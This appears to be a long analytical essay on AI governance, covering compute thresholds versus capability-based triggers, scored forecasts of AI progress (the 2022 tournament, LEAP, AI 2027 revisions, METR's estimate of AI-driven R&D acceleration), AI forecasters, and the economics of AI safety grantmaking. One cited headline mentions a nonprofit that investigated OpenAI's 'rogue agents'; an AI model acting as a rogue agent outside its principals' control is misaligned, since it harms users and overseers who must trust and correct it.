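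There is also direct evidence that AI progress can accelerate without faster growth in training computation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to Globaia's summary, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to AI helping the researchers and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, so an official who tracked only FLOP totals would have missed the acceleration.

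The main argument for keeping the thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before it starts, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Kumar and Manning therefore defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Computation may also matter more than the recent acceleration suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that many better algorithms work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if developers could not keep enlarging their training runs. Davidson adds that METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks counts against this.

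A rule could instead respond to ability, or to how fast ability is growing. Anthropic's scaling policy already has such a trigger, which applies when progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. The measurement is too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold, whereas two engineers with the same records would rarely disagree for long about whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. METR's best guess was a factor of two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and including other companies' models in the baseline lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had also redacted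 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not redo the calculation.

The AI Act combines the two approaches. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities and its number of users. The AI Office has to notice a small but dangerous model before that power can be used, and a database that covers small models poorly will do little to help it find one.

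## Scored forecasts and what decision-makers did with them

If a forecast gives a date and a probability, anyone can score it once the date has passed. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, and he began to keep score (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the tournament demonstrated that careful scorekeeping can identify people who forecast much better than a simple baseline, whom forecasters call superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters' worst results since then have been on AI progress.

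The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive, so a forecaster who gives 5% to something that then happens scores 0.90 on that question.

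### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about how well AI systems would do on difficult tests.

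| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (school and university subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

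The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Optimism may therefore explain their better results on AI as much as knowledge does.

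Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. To improve on extrapolation, a forecaster has to know why a particular trend is about to change.

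Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, with similar results. Experts and superforecasters both predicted too little progress, and the actual score on MATH was at the far edge of what they had thought possible. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had corrected much of the error while the superforecasters had not. This is better evidence that knowledge of the field helps.

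In the 2022 tournament, people who were accurate about the near future also didn't share a view of the distant future. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is no reason to trust someone's probability of human extinction.

### The expert panel and the yearly surveys

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it describes in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Panellists answer new questions every month and sometimes answer old ones again, so the institute can see how their views change.

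Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panellists forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best model's result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. That was already close to both median forecasts for the end of the year.

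*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were closer but still too low. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

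Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, made the same mistake. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd didn't fully appreciate how much progress a small rise in a low score can represent. If a score doubles each year, a rise from 2% to 4% looks unimportant, but the same rate later takes it from 20% to 40%.

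Forecasters predicted AI's effects more accurately than its abilities. Most expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Their forecasts would have been fairly useful to an official who works on unemployment rather than on dangerous models.

Forecasts in the yearly surveys have been both too high and too low. Respondents to the survey for 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, opened the survey for 2026 in January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its own development, and cannot be fully scored until the year ends.

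### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions with dates. In February 2026, the self-assessment *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% when more data came in, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario places 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and about 27 months at 90%.

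The individual predictions behind the grade differed widely in how they turned out. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was either 1.04 or 0.66 times as fast as predicted, depending on which curve one uses, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, while a plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75% even in February.

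The forecasters' own expectations moved away from the scenario and then back towards it. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at about the start of 2027. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that he moved it to mid-2028 in April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again and changed the forecasting method. The forecasters had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody could say what horizon would amount to full automation, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

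The largest revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

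METR's assessment of Anthropic moved them more than anything else. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed staff as well as examining internal data. It found that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. That is a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up came from AI itself. Combining the two gives

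1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which is the figure that Lifland and colleagues use for the acceleration due to AI. It puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

They then kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The simpler methods deserve more trust here, because a model whose forecast has just missed badly may be wrong in ways that none of its runs capture. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The starting figure, METR's factor of 1.9, could also be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up from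 AI of only 8%.

Still, the authors changed their forecast the way forecasters should. They had published a probability for the event in advance, so readers can see how surprised they were, and they named the evidence that changed their minds. The forecast moved in the same direction in April, August and November, which is a mild sign that they had been reacting too slowly, though three such moves could happen by chance.

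### AI systems as forecasters

AI may soon do part of the forecaster's job. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model tested, against 0.081 for superforecasters. That is roughly the difference between always giving the correct answer a 68% probability and always giving it 72%.

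The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. Panel members had expected this to happen later. In a survey published in February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would pass the benchmark in 2028, and the median expert predicted 2030.

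Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from people working largely alone, and uses statistical adjustments to compare them with AI answers to different questions. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's answers almost exactly matched the prediction-market prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten those prices. The 527 included the superforecasters' median, so this objection also applies to the humans.

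The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human data. It compares a team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
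| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. But the best individual forecasters are still hard to beat, and four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

The AI forecasts are also cheap. The best entrants in the autumn 2025 bot tournament typically cost about $1.40 a question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. People who want a career putting probabilities on ordinary news events are therefore entering a shrinking field.

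Forecasts about AI and conditional forecasts matter more for AI governance than ordinary forecasts do, and they are harder to automate. AI forecasters are as bad as people at predicting AI. Scott Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 the best AI and human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Conditional forecasts estimate what would follow if someone made a particular decision. In Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

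Conditional forecasts are difficult because the condition is itself evidence about the outcome. Suppose an official asks whether thefts of model weights will be more common if Congress passes a security law. The answer might be yes because Congress is more likely to pass the law when thefts are already rising, but the official wanted to know what effect the law would have. The institute is using a computer strategy game to study how well AI systems distinguish what a condition predicts from what it causes. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

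### Whether forecasts change decisions

Governments pay attention to forecasts, but none of the examples here shows that an official decided anything differently as a result. IARPA funded the tournament that identified superforecasters, and Good Judgment has government clients. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which 30 countries backed, projected the growth of training computation to 2030. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said in a *New York Times* interview that he had read *AI 2027*.

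The clearest uses of forecasts are in the plans of people who build things. The SL5 Task Force planned its draft standard around the date when companies might need it, and Anthropic's scaling policy has a trigger based on the measured rate of AI progress. Forecasts are much less evident in laws. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use fixed compute thresholds, and EU lawmakers did not cite a revised forecast among their reasons for postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

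Funders may be easier to influence. Alexander says that politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts, but that the communities most involved in AI safety, which include many of its grantmakers, are easy to persuade. Alexander knows those communities well, but nobody has tested this impression.

Some experimental evidence suggests that officials respond to probabilities, though it doesn't concern AI. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national-security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the chances stated either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information first. But these decisions had no real consequences, and an official who manages a budget and answers to a minister may behave differently.

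An accurate forecast can be useless if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a regulator can spend 10 units on preparing for a dangerous model, and being unprepared would cost 100 units if the model arrives. It should prepare whenever the probability is above 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If a superb forecaster moves the estimate from 40% to 70%, the decision stays the same, because the regulator should prepare either way. But if a less skilled forecaster correctly moves it from 5% to 20%, the regulator should now prepare, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units.

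The November revision can be judged in the same way. It matters a great deal to a company that planned to have SL5 protection in 2028, because the models it most wants to protect might arrive a year earlier. If the company believes the new date, it should put more of its effort into measures it can finish within months. The revision makes no difference to a company that was already building its defences as fast as it could.

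### Objections to forecasting as governance work

Some critics say that forecasts about AI are too vague to act on. For example, people could argue for years about whether Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to fix this by defining the term precisely, and then gives the prediction about a 6% chance. Precise definitions can cause other problems. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence sets strict conditions on ability and cost, but forecasters are predicting whether most panellists will agree that those conditions have been met. The institute that runs LEAP had to correct its report on a question of this type after readers found an error in how it had framed the forecast. Other questions are easy to settle but of little use to a regulator. Good Judgment cites one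 from ForecastBench about whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

Another objection is that predictions of superhuman AI draw attention away from harm that AI already does. An hour that a legislator spends on predictions about 2027 is an hour not spent on fraud or biased hiring software. Forecasters can reply that their methods also apply to nearer problems, and LEAP has covered losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This defends forecasting as a method, but not its most famous products, which are about superhuman AI. The tournament's finding on long-run beliefs supports the critics here. If accuracy on benchmarks doesn't indicate who is right about catastrophe, a legislator has little basis for putting the probability of a distant catastrophe ahead of documented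 harm. The objection is weaker against forecasts for the next year or two, which can be checked against later events.

The most serious worry is that short timelines encourage a race. Lifland and colleagues instead use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. But they also warn that China could probably steal the method for training one, and a reader who fears China could take the same forecast as a reason to hurry. Vance's interview shows how this can happen, because when he was asked whether the United States could pause, he said he didn't know, since China might not pause too.

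Forecasters can answer that withholding forecasts wouldn't stop the companies, which know more than anyone about how fast their models are improving. METR's estimate came from Anthropic's internal data, and without public forecasts, mostly voters and officials would be left uninformed. This argument is good for the companies but weaker for rival governments, some of which might otherwise have paid less attention. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Vance doubted whether the other side would stop, so a forecast of this kind is less likely to speed up a race if negotiators also have a reliable way to check that the other side has stopped.

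## Grant records and what they show about grantmaking

Philanthropic foundations fund much of the early work on tools that would let rival governments check on each other, because such tools have few customers at first. Most public information about the results comes from the funders and the groups they support. Even the fullest account of grantmaking as a job, 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, is by a former employee of Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

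### From finding a project to renewing the grant

A grantmaker first has to find people worth funding. Some go to conferences, or read new research and ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars. Others publish a request for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects. The grantmaker then judges both the plan and the people who would carry it out. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so a careful grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to experts with no stake in the project.

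If the project looks good, the grantmaker writes a recommendation for whoever approves the money. A grant may cover everything an organisation does or only one project, and a later instalment may depend on a milestone. Afterwards the grantmaker and grantee keep in touch, sometimes every other week and sometimes once a year, until the grant comes up for renewal.

AI safety grantmakers rely less on calculation than grantmakers in some other fields. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers mostly combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Coefficient Giving wants each dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it applies that test only to global health and wellbeing.

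In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient. In passive grantmaking, Hazell judged proposals that people sent in, though a grantmaker can also suggest a bigger budget, a different plan or an extra hire. In active grantmaking, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the think tank IAPS start one on practical policy skills. IAPS had already considered the idea, and the suggestion and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

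Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, acknowledges in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that active grantmaking takes far more work per dollar at first. He thinks it can be worthwhile later, when the new organisation can use much larger grants. Finding a project idea is also a separate task from finding a founder. IFP, for example, pays people for ideas they don't intend to carry out themselves, then helps look for a leader.

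Technical knowledge helps most when a proposal sounds good but wouldn't work. Suppose an applicant wants $800,000 to finish the classifier that tells large training runs from other data-centre jobs, and reports that it is right 98% of the time. If 100 of every 10,000 jobs are large training runs, the classifier will flag 98 of them along with 198 other jobs, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false. A technical grantmaker would notice this and ask whether anyone had tried to disguise a job during the tests, whereas a generalist might be impressed by the 98% figure and fund the project.

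Grantmakers also affect which proposals they receive. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a former theory researcher who joined Coefficient's technical AI safety team, reports spending most working time on getting better proposals. A colleague added that Mendel's knowledge of interpretability and theory had led to better applications in those areas, faster and more varied grants, and better choices among them. Mendel and the colleague were both recruiting at the time. A critic replied that most Coefficient grantmakers still don't understand the hardest parts of alignment, and thought they had trouble learning because most researchers who talk to them want money for something specific.

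### How much money there is, and who directs it

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The more recent figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, except those credited to 80,000 Hours in the table.

| Year | Funding for AI safety | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million (80,000 Hours) | All donors |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving |
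| 2025 | $351 million, or over $400 million (80,000 Hours) | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion planned | Coefficient Giving |

The 2017 figure of $9 million is too low. In March of that year Open Philanthropy (2017), as Coefficient was then called, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years, and one year of that grant exceeds the whole figure. Going from $9 million to $400 million is a 44-fold increase. Adding the first $10 million for OpenAI to the 2017 total reduces the increase to 21-fold, and adding all $30 million reduces it to about tenfold.

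The two figures for 2025 may differ because the larger one includes biosecurity. Coefficient's $351 million is for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Adding the $65 million it gave for biosecurity that year makes $416 million, which fits the total of over $400 million that Coefficient privately told 80,000 Hours.

Only part of this money supports technical governance work. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. On the governance side, Epoch AI received $68 million over three years to expand its data and benchmarking work, more than double its total for the previous four years.

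In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had low confidence in the estimate, which took 20 minutes, and including programme leaders and advisers raised it to 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people directed $1 billion a year, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million. A commenter estimated that the average at the time was closer to $10 million.

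Averages also depend heavily on grant size. Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and expected to give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. It ended up giving $157 million across more than 200 grants. Whoever investigated the grant to Resolution moved more money with that one decision than the whole team did in 2025. The amount a grantmaker moves is therefore a poor measure of the work or good judgment behind it.

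### Shortages of projects, money and grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, then in charge of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, complained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that good grants were hard to find. The organisation had wanted to spend faster since about 2015. Muehlhauser gave three reasons why it couldn't:

- Few people shared its focus on the very long-term future, and even fewer had the skills for governance work.
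- Nobody knew which nearer goals would help. After hundreds of hours of discussion, experienced people in the field still disagreed about whether faster AI progress raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe.
- It was difficult to define research projects that would settle such questions and that people with other motives could carry out.

Muehlhauser described a different shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement he posted in May 2026 as lukeprog (2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but there were too few people to find and check the projects. He estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

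These two accounts can be reconciled, because in both years Muehlhauser's organisation had more money than good proposals. In 2021 Muehlhauser treated the lack of proposals as a fact about the field. By 2026 Coefficient had a list of dozens of projects it wanted to start, including new outside auditors and better technology for verifying agreements, and it expected its staff to find founders for them. This plan works only if the projects are good. The list shows that Coefficient is more confident than it was in 2021 about which projects would help, but it doesn't show that they would.

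Money was also short in between. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a 2023 post based mostly on word of mouth, reported that the problem had reversed within a month or two and that one grant round had received far more applications than it could fund. A career lasts longer than any of these shortages, so someone who becomes a grantmaker because of the current one is relying on it to continue.

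The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a projection by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. In this projection, the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them, and giving away 10% a year would release $37 billion. Only some of this would go to AI safety, and the projection assumes that both companies list their shares. If the shares lost half their value, annual giving would also halve, perhaps just when outside scrutiny of AI companies was most needed.

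Funders can't reliably predict even their own spending. Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that would grow later. Within about six months, Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

### What moving $30 million is worth

Muehlhauser wrote that if Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. On this account a new grantmaker does not create $30 million of funding. The grantmaker makes it arrive a year sooner, so the gain is what the money would have lost by waiting:

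gain = M × d,

where M is the money moved and d is the share of its value that a year's delay destroys. If d is between 20% and 50%, moving $30 million is worth $6 million to $15 million of present funding, and moving $100 million is worth $20 million to $50 million.

Nobody has measured d, and it varies between grants. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and used a grant to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, so almost all of that grant's value depended on speed. An established group with a year's funding in reserve might lose very little by waiting. Delay can even help if the funder learns in the meantime that a project is a bad idea, which was a serious possibility when nobody agreed on which goals were useful.

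The delay may also last longer than a year. If Coefficient stays short of staff, next year's grantmakers will be busy with next year's money, and the $30 million will stay unspent until the shortage ends. At a loss of 20% a year, the money would keep only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its value after five years, so granting it now would save about $20 million of value.

On the other hand, a foundation might give its unspent AI money to another cause. In July 2026 Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which finds cost-effective health charities (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). If the unspent money would otherwise go to GiveWell, hiring a grantmaker to spend it on AI governance would mean giving up the lives it would have saved. Whether the hire was worthwhile would then depend on how AI governance compares with malaria prevention, which a calculation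 about delay could not settle.

The estimate of $6 million to $15 million also assumes that the new grantmaker chooses as well as whoever would have spent the money later. Let q be the value of the new grantmaker's choices per dollar, compared with those later choices. The gain is then M × (q − 1 + d), which for $30 million gives:

| Quality of the new grantmaker's choices (q) | Waiting costs 20% | Waiting costs 50% |
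|---|---|---|
| 30% worse | −$3 million | $6 million |
| The same | $6 million | $15 million |
| 30% better | $15 million | $24 million |

So when waiting costs little, good judgment matters more than speed, and a poor grantmaker can do less good than a bank account.

Mendel disputes the argument that even a skilled newcomer might get worse grants to work on because existing staff would have made the best ones anyway. In the year to late 2025, Coefficient's technical team tripled in size and roughly tripled its giving, and Mendel's team thought the quality of its grants had stayed about the same. This is the best available evidence that extra staff make a difference, but the team was judging its own grants. The team also published a large request for proposals and simplified its approvals in the same period, so the new staff can't account for all of the growth.

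Changes in procedure can partly replace hiring. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations in 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In August alone it committed $352 million for AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient says staff time still limits it. But if its existing grantmakers can handle several times as much money, each new hire adds less than the old averages suggest.

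Finally, the grantmaker gives up another job. If that job would have been research worth $2 million of present funding a year, the lower estimate of $6 million falls to $4 million, which still favours grantmaking. But for someone who moves $10 million a year, a 20% loss from waiting comes to only $2 million, so the two jobs are equally valuable. Muehlhauser's claim is therefore plausible for a good grantmaker at Coefficient who moves at least $30 million, and much weaker for one at a smaller fund.

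### Why good organisations still need money

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker, asked why well-known organisations lack money if millions of dollars are sitting unspent. He named five, including METR and the research training programme MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits people for a month or two to give millions to groups like these on fairly simple grounds. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it doesn't and the fund should stop.

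Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't check every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal.

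Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Only the last two of Muehlhauser's reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more staff would not help a group that wants a different funder or one that falls below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient has not published a numerical standard for AI safety grants, so outsiders can't check how many organisations fall short.

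Muehlhauser's stronger reply was that Coefficient wanted its new grantmakers to spend most of their time on strategy and on starting organisations. Nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, by contrast, go to people who apply. This answers Alexander only if the new organisations would be much better than more money for the old ones, since giving $10 million each to five known groups would take little staff time.

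Marcus Abramovitch made a related objection using rough arithmetic. If about 1,400 people work on AI safety and there are 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker covers 28 workers, or about three organisations of average size. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants. Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers gives between 23 and 47 workers each. A commenter familiar with space technology, where experts assess 75-page applications, also thought the number of workers per grantmaker looked low.

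A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio left out people who would join the field if someone funded them. Some of the work goes far beyond approving renewals. One colleague, for example, had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of the most pressing problems in information security and on new programmes to address them. Abramovitch was not convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

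The ratio makes it hard to believe that renewals alone are overwhelming the staff, but it is little evidence of the value of starting new organisations. In a later comment on the same post, another reader called the success of active grantmaking the key question and said they had seen no evidence to justify much confidence in it. Someone replied in partial agreement and named several possible successes. Like the historical examples of useful measuring instruments, the list is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed.

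### Experience and written criteria

Other critics doubt that the funders know how to choose grants. In 2025 the head of a small Washington advocacy group, which closed after several funders turned it down, reviewed the public profiles of grantmakers at the five largest institutional funders. The review found that almost none had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and provides much of the funding for AI safety. About four times as many had a background in research as in political advocacy, which might lead them to overrate research proposals.

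The same critic complained that funders had no formal way to score proposals. Open Philanthropy published criteria for governance grants, such as an applicant's record and the project's cost, but did not weight them. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, scored each proposal from −5 to +5 without defining what earned a point. By contrast, in the grant competitions the critic had once helped run for American homelessness services, an applicant could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised.

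Funders gave several answers. One grantmaker said applicants would game fixed targets. For example, an advocacy group scored on meetings with congressional staff might arrange hundreds of useless ones. Another said no functioning fund used formal criteria, which is wrong, since several foundations publish theirs. A third had hoped to compare projects by how much they reduced the risk of catastrophe per dollar, but had come to think nobody could estimate this correctly.

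Grantmakers would still need to use judgment with a written score, but the score would show where they used it. Suppose a funder gives a research paper 3 out of 10 for its chance of affecting a law and 9 for originality, and gives an advocacy campaign 8 and 2. With equal weights, the paper scores 6 and the campaign 5. If the chance of affecting a law counts for 60%, the campaign scores 5.6 and the paper 5.4. A funder that writes down its weights has to defend them, and an applicant can see why the proposal failed. The critic agreed that grantmakers should be free to overrule the score if they explain why.

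The critic's group had lost its funding, which is a reason to be careful with the claim that funders undervalue advocacy. The complaint about experience doesn't depend on that claim, and Coefficient has since addressed part of the complaint by hiring Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. A technically skilled person who wants to make governance grants would need to learn how laws pass or work with someone who knows.

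### Grants in hindsight

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the most disputed in the field. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a broader partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance work there. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

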